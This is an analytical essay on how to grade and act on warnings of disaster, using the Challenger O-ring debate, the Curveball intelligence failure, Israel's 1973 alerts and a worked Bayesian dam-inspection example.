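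Some events have nothing to be compared with. If an engineer persuades a company to reinforce a dam, nobody can observe an identical dam without the reinforcement. Historians then have to judge the warning from records, such as photographs of the crack or measurements of the leak. If nobody kept any, the warning stays undetermined, and the engineer can't claim it as a success or rule out a false alarm.

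"Postponed" can become an excuse in the same way. Someone who predicts a crash every year and explains each quiet year as a delay will be right eventually. A claim of postponement is credible if independent evidence shows that the date moved, as C-72 does for Hitler's attack, or if the source reported the delay before the old date passed. Otherwise, each missed date should count against the source until such evidence appears. By that rule, the Dutch had some reason to trust Sas less by December 1939, even though Oster had told him the truth about November.

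## Grading a warning by what it says and shows

The Dutch could not see Hitler's orders in November 1939. People who receive a warning must judge it by its wording, the evidence that comes with it and whatever else they know that day. They can grade it more fairly if they write down their grades before they know the outcome, so that nobody can adjust them later.

The first step is to split the warning into claims, because most warnings mix three kinds. "The dam has a two-metre crack" is a claim of fact, "the dam will fail this spring" is a prediction, and "empty the reservoir" is advice. An engineer could be right about the crack, wrong about the spring, and wrong again about the remedy if lowering the water by a few metres would do. Each claim needs its own answers to six questions:

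| Question | An answer that earns credit | An answer that earns little |
|---|---|---|
| How specific is it? | "A two-metre crack in the east wall" | "Serious problems at the dam" |
| By when? | "When the reservoir fills this spring" | "Sooner or later" |
| Through what mechanism? | "Water gets into the crack and washes out the earth behind it" | "It isn't safe" |
| What evidence can others check? | Photographs, measurements, a place to look | "Everyone here is worried" |
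| Does the speaker's access cover this claim? | An inspector describes the wall she inspected | The same inspector describes the owner's motives |
| What would show it wrong? | "If the crack hasn't grown by March, I'm mistaken" | Nothing |

Some claims need slightly different questions. Advice is neither true nor false, so the last question becomes what would lead the speaker to withdraw it. A warning about a risk can give a rate instead of a deadline. Before STS-121, for example, NASA's engineers thought of the foam danger in terms of 100 flights.

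The question about access matters most for insiders, whose position usually lets them learn more about the present than about the future. Sorge could report what the German ambassador believed, but neither man had any part in Hitler's decision.

Keeping the six answers separate is better than adding them up, because a total would let vivid detail make up for missing evidence. Curveball would have scored well on specificity. Each added detail also makes a claim less probable, since it is one more thing that could be wrong.

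### Why vague warnings earn little credit

A warning deserves credit for coming true only to the extent that it could have turned out wrong. For example, rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's two booster rockets against hot gas. By January 1986 engineers had inspected the boosters from 23 flights, and on 14 of those flights gas or heat had affected at least one O-ring. Someone who said before each of those flights that "the seals will give trouble" would have been right about 61 per cent of the time without knowing anything about seals.

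A more exact prediction would have been much harder to get right by luck. Gas had leaked past the first ring in a *field joint* on only two of the 23 flights. Field joints were the joints between booster segments that workers assembled at the launch site. If a real expert's predictions come true 90 per cent of the time, a correct prediction that "the seals will give trouble" has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.5, as evidence that the speaker is an expert and not guessing. For "gas will get past the first ring in a field joint", the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.09, or about 10.

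Listeners can estimate this ratio when they hear the warning, because it depends on how often such things happen anyway. A low ratio is a reason to ask for details, which the speaker may have left out through caution or because a contract forbids sharing them. It is not evidence that there is no danger, but an inspector won't know where to look until someone provides the details.

### The night before the Challenger launch

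On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. NASA planned to launch Challenger the next morning. Ebeling called in the company's engineers, and that evening they argued for a delay on a conference call with NASA. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned many of the people on the call.

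The engineers argued that cold could make the O-rings seal too late. When a booster ignited, its field joints opened slightly, and the first O-ring in each joint had to move across and seal the gap within a fraction of a second. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed late, hot gas would leak past it, which engineers call *blow-by*. By then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring, the only one left, to work.

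The engineers had two main pieces of evidence. The first came from a flight in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and burnt the grease behind it black. The second was a laboratory test, which Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) describe. Boisjoly's colleague Arnie Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then drew them slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

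Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. George Hardy of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff said they would leave the line for five minutes and came back after about thirty. By then their managers, including Lund, had overruled Boisjoly and Thompson. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

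The claims of fact were the best part of the warning, given what people knew that evening. Boisjoly had inspected the burnt joints himself and had photographs, and anyone with two plates could repeat Thompson's test. There was also evidence against the warning, since four boosters had fired on the ground with their rings at 47 to 50°F without leaking. The prediction was good too, because it named a joint, a mechanism and the next morning's launch. Its main weakness was that it lacked a probability and concerned temperatures more than 20 degrees below those of any earlier flight.

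The advice was the weakest part of the warning. The limit of 53°F was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody had evidence that the rings became dangerous at 52°F. Robison and colleagues explain that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until somebody had found and fixed the fault. Because NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying, the engineers felt unable to argue for this again and proposed a temperature limit instead. The blow-by at 75°F, which badly weakened their case for the limit, would have been good evidence for grounding the shuttle.

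Engineers at Marshall had warned about the same joint earlier. Tests in 1977 showed it opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated it would close. A Marshall memo of January 1978 called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The memo scores well on mechanism and evidence, and it came three years before the first shuttle flight, when a new design would have been easier. But it gave no date or rate of failure and did not concern the cold. After 24 safe returns, managers could easily think experience had refuted the warning.

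### The flights without damage

The Presidential Commission found that managers had looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage only among flights with damage. The flights with damaged field joints took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which seem to show no pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. The table uses the Commission's flight-by-flight list and its definition of damage, which covers erosion, blow-by and excessive heating. It omits one flight whose boosters sank.

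| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with damage where the nozzle joins the booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–58°F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 63°F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 71–76°F | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 77–81°F | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 23 | 7 | 13 |

All four flights below 65°F had field-joint damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

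(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20),

or about 1 in 250. That overstates the case a little, because somebody who has already seen the data can choose the cut-off that gives the most striking result.

Another possible explanation was a change in how NASA tested the seals. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check them. In early 1984 NASA raised the pressure of this test in the field joints, and engineers suspected that the stronger blast was making holes in the putty that protected the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. Among the 15 flights from then on, field joints were damaged on all four cold flights and on 2 of the 11 warm ones. That would happen by luck about 1 time in 90, so the link with temperature is weaker than it first looked but still there.

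The pattern also depends on separating the two kinds of joint. Nozzle joints often suffered damage in warm weather too, so anyone who counted all O-ring damage together would have found it on 10 of the 19 warm flights and seen a much weaker link to cold. The engineers had a reason to separate the joints in advance. Thiokol had told NASA in August 1985 that the field joint was the greater risk because its second ring might lose contact with the metal.

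Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, used the 23 flights in 1989 to estimate the risk that Challenger had faced. They used logistic regression, which assumes that

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature,

where p is the chance of damage, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the flights. They then estimated how likely it was that the damage would end in catastrophe. At 31°F (−1°C), the temperature of Challenger's joints, they put the probability of a catastrophic failure in a field joint at 13 per cent or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses their paper to show the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

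The 13 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. If it is about right, Challenger had roughly an 87 per cent chance of avoiding this failure, and the engineers' warning would have deserved the same grade if the shuttle had avoided it.

### Could the engineers have drawn that table?

Edward Tufte, an American writer on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts for the launch. Robison and colleagues quote his criticism at length. Thiokol prepared 13 charts, but none set damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte calculated that 92 per cent of the temperature data were missing. He also thought the engineers had concentrated on the wrong kind of damage, blow-by, which invited the comparison with the warm flight that had blow-by in its field joints but no erosion there. In his view, nobody would have dared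 to launch after seeing a proper graph.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the numbers. They knew the O-ring temperature for only two flights, at 53 and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, as part of a long data request, and had received nothing. The engineers also had a good reason to stress blow-by, because they feared that cold rings would not seal at all. They did compare the two flights. At 53°F the grease was jet black over as much as 110 degrees of the joint's circumference, while at 75°F it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees.

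Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures. That complaint does not affect the table above, because the Commission's figures are all calculated joint temperatures. But if Robison and colleagues are right about what the engineers knew, nobody on the call could have drawn either the misleading graph of seven damaged flights or the better one of all 23.

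Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so some caution is warranted, but the reply is convincing on this point. Tufte correctly identified what the charts lacked, but he wrongly assumed that the engineers could have supplied it that night. Air temperatures from old weather reports would have been a poor substitute. When the shuttle with the 53°F rings took off, the air was at 64°F. The rings were colder than the air because the shuttle had stood through several days of cold.

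The reply is less convincing when it defends the argument the engineers did make. Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are a weak basis for a general rule, and rely on the principle that engineers should avoid unusual risks. Somebody on the call could also have asked what evidence would show the warning was wrong. If cold did not matter, the undamaged flights should have been about as cold as the damaged ones. Asking would have exposed the gap in the data, which was a reason to wait even if nobody could fill it before morning.

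### How the decision looked from inside

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, set out to study the launch as a case of wrongdoing. The Commission had reported that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she closely examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found, in the thirteenth month of her research, that all three had complied with NASA's rules. She eventually concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct.

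Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes how weak the warning looked to the people who received it. The engineers hurried to finish before NASA began fuelling the shuttle at half past midnight. They divided the charts among themselves, and nobody checked them as a set. The engineers recommended a limit of 53°F, but their charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. Managers had seen some of the charts before, in presentations recommending launch. The same engineers had repeatedly advised NASA to fly despite damaged rings, and all but two of them agreed that their analysis that night had flaws and was unlikely to persuade anyone.

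The record of the evening may also be lopsided. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. According to Vaughan, some engineers did favour it, but the Commission called only the opponents as witnesses. Both accounts could be true if the supporters kept quiet during the call.

Vaughan's account explains how conscientious managers could give the warning a low grade, which was partly justified on the advice alone, but it does not show that they drew the right conclusion from that grade. NASA normally required its contractors to prove that a shuttle was ready. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol instead found itself trying to prove that night that the booster would fail, and could not. NASA demanded numbers to support a recommendation to stop, just as it would have for a recommendation to fly. Vaughan thinks that engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough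 to stop a launch, though she adds that this is easier to see in retrospect.

### A test with the ending removed

Everybody who reads about Challenger knows how it ended, so their opinion of the charts is a poor test of their judgement. Business schools avoid this problem with an exercise called Carter Racing, which turns the O-ring data into a motor-racing problem. Engine failures stand in for the damaged rings, and students decide whether to race on an unusually cold day. According to a poster in the online forum thread *Carter Racing Exercise?*, they are told that the facts match the Challenger launch only after they have made their decision.

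*Speed Ventures A* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021) appears to tell the same story under a new name. Two team owners have an hour to decide whether to withdraw from a race. A sponsor that has already paid them $40,000 may offer a contract worth $1 million a year if their car finishes in the top five. If they withdraw, they get back half of their $15,000 entry fee. In part B, one owner has concluded from a colleague's data that temperature is not the problem, and calls the engine mechanic for an opinion.

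The exercise is a good test of whether people ask for missing data. It is a weaker test of whether they would have launched Challenger, because the players risk only an engine and some money. A student who chooses to race may be making a reasonable bet, and might be much more careful with seven lives at stake.

It also has the same selection problem as the histories. It is based on a disaster, so the cautious choice is always right, and a student who opposed every risk would seem to have good judgment. A fairer version would give half the class data from a case in which the warning was mistaken. Researchers could test the six grading questions in the same way, by taking true and false warnings from a complete pool, removing the names and outcomes, and checking whether graders gave the true ones higher marks.

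### Signs, warnings and persuasion

Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that researchers should distinguish signs and indications of a coming conflict from warnings about it. The burnt grease on the boosters was a sign, while Lund's recommendation was a warning. Historians who count both as warnings will greatly overestimate how many warnings officials received.

Christoph Meyer and Florian Otto developed the idea with Chiara De Franco in *Warning about War*, a book on what makes warnings of foreign conflicts persuasive. Meyer had begun to doubt the usual complaint that governments ignore plentiful, timely and accurate warnings. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, he wondered whether the literature exaggerated how good the warnings were. The book concludes that it did. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*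 (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) argues that earlier research over-counted warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were.

The first Thiokol call on 27 January shows why it is difficult to count ignored warnings. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, told the Commission that he had heard the company recommend a delay, but Stanley Reinartz, another manager on the call, had heard it raise questions that needed looking into. A historian who lists the call as an ignored warning is accepting Lovingood's account over Reinartz's.

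This approach is useful for deciding which warnings to include in a pool, and for insiders who want officials to listen. But false claims can also be persuasive, and Curveball's convinced many people. A grader has to ask both whether an official should have believed the warning and why the official did or didn't.

### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy meant their checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient", to identify true warnings. Their book *Warnings* (2017) uses "Cassandras", after the prophetess in Greek myth, for people who accurately predicted a disaster but were not believed. The checklist's factors fall into four groups, which Big Think lists as the person giving the warning, the decision-makers, the predicted event and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors and notes that Clarke and Eddy leave their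 weighting to an analyst's judgement.

In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke claims that shared attributes should help distinguish in advance between someone who is likely to be right and a baseless scaremonger. But he describes the more powerful factors as determinants of whether people ignored the expert, which is a separate question from whether the expert was right. For example, "diffusion of responsibility" means that no official feels in charge of the problem. This can explain why a true warning failed, but it would affect a false warning in the same way, so it doesn't help tell the two apart.

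Only a few of the factors, such as whether the warner is a technical expert and relies on data, are relevant to whether the warning is true, and even these came only from cases in which the warner turned out to be right.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who invests for a living, tried the checklist on warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a fraud. The reviewer rated the person giving the warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and the event and the critics low. Those ratings would have given the warnings somewhat low priority, although the book uses Madoff as an example of a warning that came true. Clarke and Eddy might well score the case differently, in which case the result depends heavily on who is scoring. The six questions would have been more useful here, since experts who doubted Madoff could have suggested simple ways to catch some of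 his lies.

The reviewer also tried the checklist on other warnings, including one about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, and the answer each time was "maybe". The checklist may still help an organisation identify the warnings it is likely to overlook, which it can then grade by their content.

### The warnings they backed in 2017

Clarke and Eddy also applied their checklist to seven dangers that had not yet happened, which makes it possible to see how their choices have fared. This is how the seven stood in December 2026:

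| Danger | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic | Covid-19 appeared in late 2019 and killed millions of people |
| Rapid rise in sea level | The seas were still rising, but the date for the extreme forecast was decades away |
| Nuclear winter | No nuclear war had taken place |
| Asteroid impact | No catastrophic impact; in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in a test |
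| Artificial intelligence | Systems had become far more capable, but none had taken control from humans |
| Insecure devices on the internet | Attackers had hijacked many such devices, without a catastrophe on the scale of the others |
| Gene editing | A Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018; no wider disaster had followed |

One of the seven dangers had clearly arrived, and most of the other six belong in the undetermined group rather than with the false alarms. Large asteroids strike so rarely that nine years without a strike are almost no evidence about the risk, and the warnings about nuclear winter depend on a war that has not happened. A success rate for the checklist would mean little until more of the six have resolved.

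The pandemic warning was a success for the checklist, but a modest one, because pandemics recur and an undated warning of another was very likely to come true eventually. Bayesian Investor complained in 2018 that the chapter was vague about whether governments were preparing adequately, and expected experts to call the precautions inadequate however good they were. The general advice to prepare was still sound.

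The sea-level warning does better on the grading questions. It came from James Hansen, a climate scientist who had spent decades at NASA. Clarke reports that Hansen based it on a warm period more than 115,000 years ago, when the seas were 5 to 9 metres higher than today, and thought such a rise could come in as little as 50 years. The warning therefore includes an amount, a date and evidence other scientists can examine. But "could" and "as little as" make the forecast much less definite, and nobody will be able to call it wrong before about 2067, long after coastal cities will have to decide what to build.

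## Deciding how far to act on an unproved warning

Most people who receive a warning have to act before anyone knows whether it is true. Coastal cities, for example, can't wait until 2067 to learn whether Hansen was right about sea level rise. To decide what to do, people can first convert the warning's grade into a probability that the danger is real, then compare that probability with the action threshold for each precaution.

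### From a grade to a probability

Suppose an engineer tells the owners of a dam that a crack in the wall is growing and that the dam may fail when the reservoir fills in spring. The engineer has sent photographs and measurements. The owners have a register of earlier warnings, 5 per cent of which were about a real danger. Evidence this good came with 60 per cent of the true warnings and 15 per cent of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

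The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that the danger is real with the chance that it isn't. A base rate of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

(1 ÷ 19) × 4 = 4 ÷ 19.

Odds of 4 to 19 are a probability of 4 in 23, or about 17 per cent. The engineer's evidence has more than tripled the chance that the danger is real, but the warning is still probably wrong.

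Few organisations keep a register good enough to give an exact ratio, so the owners should try a range. If the ratio could be anything from 2 to 8, the probability is between about 10 and 30 per cent. They should not count the photographs and the measurements as separate evidence with a ratio of 4 each, which would give 46 per cent. Engineers who take photographs usually take measurements too, so that calculation would count the same diligence twice.

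### From a probability to a decision

The owners could lower the water by a few metres. This would cost $2 million in lost electricity and halve the chance of failure. Nobody lives below the dam, but a flood would do $40 million of damage. The action threshold is

cost of the precaution ÷ (share of the risk it removes × loss),

or 2 ÷ (0.5 × 40), which is 10 per cent. At 17 per cent, lowering the water prevents an average of $3.5 million in damage for $2 million, so it is worth doing. If the owners did it after every warning, whatever the evidence, they would spend $2 million a time to prevent an average of $1 million.

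Changing one figure at a time can reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Probability of danger | Action threshold | Lower the water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 10% | Yes |
| Base rate of 2% | 8% | 10% | No |
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 9.5% | 10% | No, narrowly |
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 34% | 10% | Yes |
| Precaution costs $4 million | 17% | 20% | No |
| Precaution removes a quarter of the risk | 17% | 20% | No |
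| Loss of $20 million | 17% | 20% | No |
| Loss of $400 million | 17% | 1% | Yes |

If the other figures stay the same, the owners should leave the water level as it is when the base rate is below 2.7 per cent, the likelihood ratio is below 2.1, the precaution costs more than $3.5 million or the loss is less than $23 million. The decision depends on whichever figure could plausibly be on either side of its limit. The owners probably know the price of lost electricity quite well, so there is little point in arguing about it. If they can't tell whether the likelihood ratio is 1.5 or 6, they should spend their time on the engineer's evidence.

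For the largest dangers, the size of the loss tends to matter most. If the flood would cost $400 million, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, which is below the base rate, so the owners should lower the water even if an engineer sends a warning with no evidence. That gives anyone who wants a precaution a reason to exaggerate the loss, so the owners should judge the claim about the loss as strictly as the claim about the crack.

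### Cheap checks before costly steps

The owners could also empty the reservoir, which would cost $12 million and remove the danger completely. That is $10 million more than lowering the water, which removes only half the risk, and the extra is worth paying only if the probability is above 50 per cent. On these figures, the owners should do nothing below 10 per cent, lower the water between 10 and 50 per cent, and empty the reservoir above 50 per cent.

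Before choosing, they could send divers to inspect the wall for $100,000. Suppose divers find a dangerous crack 90 per cent of the time when there is one, and wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. A report of danger would raise the probability from 17 to 65 per cent, and an all-clear would reduce it to about 2 per cent.

| Plan | Average cost, including flood damage |
|---|---|
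| Do nothing | $7.0 million |
| Lower the water now | $5.5 million |
| Empty the reservoir now | $12.0 million |
| Send divers, then empty the reservoir only if they report danger | $3.7 million |

The inspection is well worth the $100,000 because the owners' decision depends on what the divers find. If they were going to lower the water anyway, they might as well save the money.

The last plan works only if the dam survives until the divers have finished. If the reservoir is filling fast, the owners should lower the water at once and send the divers the same day. They can let the water rise again if the divers give the all-clear.

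### When several people give the same warning

Now suppose that two more engineers warn about the dam. If each has examined the wall independently and sent evidence as strong as the first engineer's, the owners can multiply the odds by 4 three times:

(1 ÷ 19) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ÷ 19.

If the three engineers reached their conclusions independently, the probability that the warning is correct is 77 per cent, enough to justify emptying the reservoir without waiting for divers. But if the other two only read the first engineer's memo and repeated it, the probability is still 17 per cent.

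Many cases fall between these extremes. A second engineer who has studied the first engineer's photographs but not the wall could notice a misreading, but not a mislabelled picture. Her agreement might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability to 24 per cent. The owners can estimate this ratio by asking how likely she would be to agree if the first engineer were wrong. To answer that, they need to know how each person learned of the crack, which matters more than how many people are worried.

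### An insider who was believed

When American intelligence agencies assessed Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 war, they mistook repetition for agreement and misjudged how much that agreement proved. Their main source was Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad and claimed inside knowledge of germ-weapon plants mounted on vehicles. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission, investigated the failure and published its *Case Study* of Iraq in 2005.

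A foreign intelligence service interviewed Curveball and passed what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the US Defense Department. Between January 2000 and September 2001 that service circulated almost 100 reports from him. Three other people seemed to confirm his story:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA declared them fabricated in May 2004 |
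| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Officials issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but analysts used his report again from July |
| A fourth source | 1 | The Commission judged this source problematic too |

In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate that attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources and stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Nobody could have known then that the asylum seeker would change his story. But the agencies already had a formal notice about the man from the exile group, so they should have counted only one man's 100 reports and one report from each of two others. The WMD Commission also noted that a steady stream of items in the president's daily briefing felt like confirmation even when they all came from the same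 source.

In December 2002 a CIA operations officer and a CIA weapons analyst argued over whether to trust Curveball. The analyst thought him reliable because his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The officer replied that the corroboration proved only that he had visited the site. The officer had the better argument, because a man who had been there and invented the laboratory would describe the buildings as well as an honest one. His accuracy about the buildings therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

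Evidence about the plants themselves was less favourable. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers took. Analysts suspected that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. They also read years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the plants were well hidden. But a search is more likely to fail if there is no plant than if there is a hidden one, so each failure should have reduced the probability that the plants existed at least a little.

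How much the analysts were to blame is open to dispute. In *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), Richard Betts blames poor collection more than poor analysis, and a review in The American Interest quotes his view that the estimate was "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". Iraq had admitted making more than 30,000 litres of biological agents before the Gulf War of 1991, so the analysts rightly started from a probability far above 5 per cent. Even the officer who opposed using Curveball thought the source had some real access and was embellishing "a bit". But the WMD Commission is right that analysts could have seen the weaknesses in their evidence at the time, and that evidence justified "probably" but not "high confidence".

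Insiders also warned about Curveball. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that interviewed him told a CIA division chief privately that Curveball might be a fabricator. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a CIA officer telephoned the agency's director, George Tenet, to warn against relying on Curveball at about midnight before the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the mobile plants to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Tenet told the Commission that he did not recall such a warning. Nobody told Powell about the doubts. A rule of believing insiders would not have helped here, because insiders were on both sides.

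The agencies also did not check their source directly. The CIA asked in December to interview Curveball, but the foreign intelligence service refused. The refusal was no reason to think his claims more likely to be true, and a war needs much better evidence than an inspection does because nobody can reverse it.

### Israel's alert in the spring of 1973

Acting on a warning that comes to nothing can also make people less likely to heed later warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. A common example is the surprise attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria on 6 October 1973, which came after earlier alarms had come to nothing.

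Israel had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967, with its army along the Suez Canal. In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December but might not go through with it. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the debate among Israel's leaders. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". The prime minister, Golda Meir, was less sure: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." In the following weeks Israel learned that Sadat had dropped the plan for the time being. The warning therefore seems to have been about a danger that was postponed, like Oster's warnings in 1939.

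In the spring of 1973, new reports suggested an attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army under a plan called Blue-White. Zeira again thought war unlikely, and again none came. The best-known figure for the cost of the alert, $10 million, comes from Sadat's memoirs, which attribute it to Dayan. The figure is weak evidence because Sadat enjoyed the idea that he had made Israel waste money.

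Even an accurate figure would not show whether the alert was a mistake. If being ready for a war would spare a country $1 billion in losses, a $10 million alert is worthwhile when the probability of war is 1 per cent. But an alert every week for a year would cost $520 million, so the country also needs some way of telling which weeks are more dangerous.

Historians disagree about what Egypt intended that spring. The usual account is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and Israel's preparations deterred them. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this, using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, that most of their measures were for the longer term, and that they called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, part of the spending attributed to the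 alert was for the parade.

The article gives a different reason for the excitement. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and the arrival of Libyan and Iraqi warplanes in Egypt in April seemed to meet that condition. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, which was a good forecast. Roger Merrick of the State Department also made a good forecast in May, when he wrote that war within six months was more likely than not without a credible American peace initiative, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*.

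The article has the stronger case on what Israeli leaders believed, because it relies on minutes from the time. Those minutes are weaker evidence of what Sadat was planning. Until historians have better Egyptian records, the spring warning should be counted among the undetermined ones.

Whichever version is right, the quiet spring made Zeira look wise. Someone who always predicts "no war" will usually be right, because most months are peaceful. Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and reputedly said he had been wrong only twice.

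Betts also reports that Elazar lost credibility after May and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. His source was a 1977 personal communication from the scholar Michael Handel, which is thin evidence for a claim about private meetings. If the 2013 article is right, Elazar had not predicted an imminent war. His colleagues may still have remembered him as having predicted one, which would have affected how they treated him in October.

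### Ashraf Marwan's last warning

On 5 October, military intelligence still rated the likelihood of war as low, but Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* treats this as deliberate risk management. It was a sensible first stage, since an alert is a small burden compared with an invasion. He and Dayan went wrong by underestimating how much the regular army would struggle without the reserves.

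Israel relied on reservists for most of its military strength, and calling them up took far longer than putting soldiers on alert. A precaution that takes a long time has to start while the threat still seems fairly unlikely, or it will not be ready in time. But mobilisation was expensive and might have provoked a war, so the leaders waited for better evidence.

It came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an adviser to Sadat. Late on 5 October he met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates the message that followed. It does well on all the grading questions from the previous section:

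- The attack would begin on 6 October, towards evening, on both fronts at once.
- The Egyptians would build five or six bridges over the canal and advance about ten kilometres.
- Egyptian airliners had left London and Munich empty that day and flown to Libya, and Egyptian warships had moved to Tobruk.
- Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99 per cent, keeping the last 1 per cent in case Sadat changed his mind.

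The airliners were especially good evidence, because an army on exercise might move troops and bridges but would have little reason to leave airline passengers behind in Munich. Marwan also had excellent access, since according to the telegram he was the official who had arranged the transfers.

The Jerusalem Post's *Revealing the source* recounts that Marwan had warned of war in December and again in the spring, and that no war followed either time. It also says that Zamir considered mentioning this when he passed on the new warning, but decided against it because there were too many other signs of war. The Daily Beast's *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War* adds that Zamir feared another false alarm and immediately asked Marwan what he based the claim on. Zamir used Marwan's mixed record well, since it led him to ask for evidence before deciding what to believe.

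Marwan's warning reached Israel at about four in the morning. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts that shortly after eight the leaders were still discussing how many reservists to call up. The attack began at 1.50 p.m., some hours earlier than Marwan had said. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* credits him with preventing a complete surprise. It also notes that the CIA made the same mistake as Israeli intelligence because it relied mostly on Israeli estimates. The two services' agreement that war was unlikely was therefore little better evidence than a single estimate.

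Some Israelis believe that Marwan was deceiving them. An article from ICGS, an Israeli research organisation, points out that documents he supplied had encouraged the belief that Egypt would not fight without long-range aircraft and Scud missiles. In 1972 Egypt adopted a smaller plan that did not need these weapons, and the article argues that he failed to report the change. This is hard to reconcile with the Jerusalem Post's account, in which he passed on the plan of attack before October, though he may have done so some time after Egypt adopted it.

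In 2023 the Mossad published transcripts of Marwan's warnings, but Middle East Eye's *Israel* reports that the argument over whether he was a double agent continues. The October telegram is a serious problem for that theory. A double agent might protect his reputation by giving a true warning too late to be useful, but he would be less likely to add, as Marwan did, that Israel might stop the war by broadcasting the plan.

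### Do false alarms stop people listening?

Israel's experience is ambiguous evidence for the cry-wolf effect. Elazar may have lost influence after May, but Marwan's earlier alarms did not stop Zamir from passing on his last one. Moretti gives a clearer example in *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks*. In December 1941, American commanders in Hawaii heard that Japanese officials in Honolulu were burning their codes. They were not alarmed, because they had received similar reports earlier in the year and nothing had happened.

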